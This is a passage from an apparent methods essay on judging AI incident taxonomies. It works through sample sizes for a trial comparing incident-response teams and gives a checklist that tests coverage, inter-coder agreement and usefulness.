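or 36 teams. Averaging four incidents per team makes the results less noisy. If a team's times on different incidents have a correlation of 0.3, the number falls by a factor of (1 + 3 × 0.3)/4 = 0.475, to 17 teams per group. That is 34 pairs, or 68 people, for about half a day. Adding a third group to compare the NIST and J-AISI schemes would require about 23 teams per group, or 138 people, after allowing for the extra comparisons.

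A trial of this size could still miss an important difference in error rates. If a taxonomy cut the share of teams that made a serious error from 40% to 20%, researchers would need about 80 teams per group to detect the drop reliably. Students might also benefit more from a taxonomy than experienced responders, who may already know most of the attacks. If a taxonomy mainly helps in the second week of an investigation, a half-day exercise wouldn't show that benefit.

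### A checklist for judging a published taxonomy

The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) lists criteria for new taxonomies, including definitions clear enough to settle disputes, a reasonable number of categories and an organisation that will keep applying the taxonomy. The criteria don't include a minimum score for agreement or evidence about responses, so the following checklist adds both.

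| Question | Test | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Does the taxonomy say what it leaves out? | Coverage | A written scope, with examples of excluded cases |
| Did anyone test it on new cases? | Coverage | Incidents that played no part in designing the classes |
| Could the coders answer "none"? | Coverage | The number of cases that fitted no class |
| How full is the largest class? | Coverage | No class that holds most cases but needs several different responses |
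| Did outsiders do the coding? | Agreement | At least two people who worked separately from the published definitions |
| How good is agreement on each class? | Agreement | Kappa or a similar measure for each class, with the number of cases |
| What happens when two classes fit? | Agreement | A rule for choosing, or permission to record both |
| Do labels keep their meaning between editions? | Agreement | Stable identifiers, and a list of changes |
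| Can staff apply the classes on the first day? | Agreement and usefulness | A test with early, incomplete evidence |
| Do different classes lead to different actions? | Usefulness | At least one decision that depends on the label |
| Do responders do better with it? | Usefulness | A comparison with similar teams that didn't have it |
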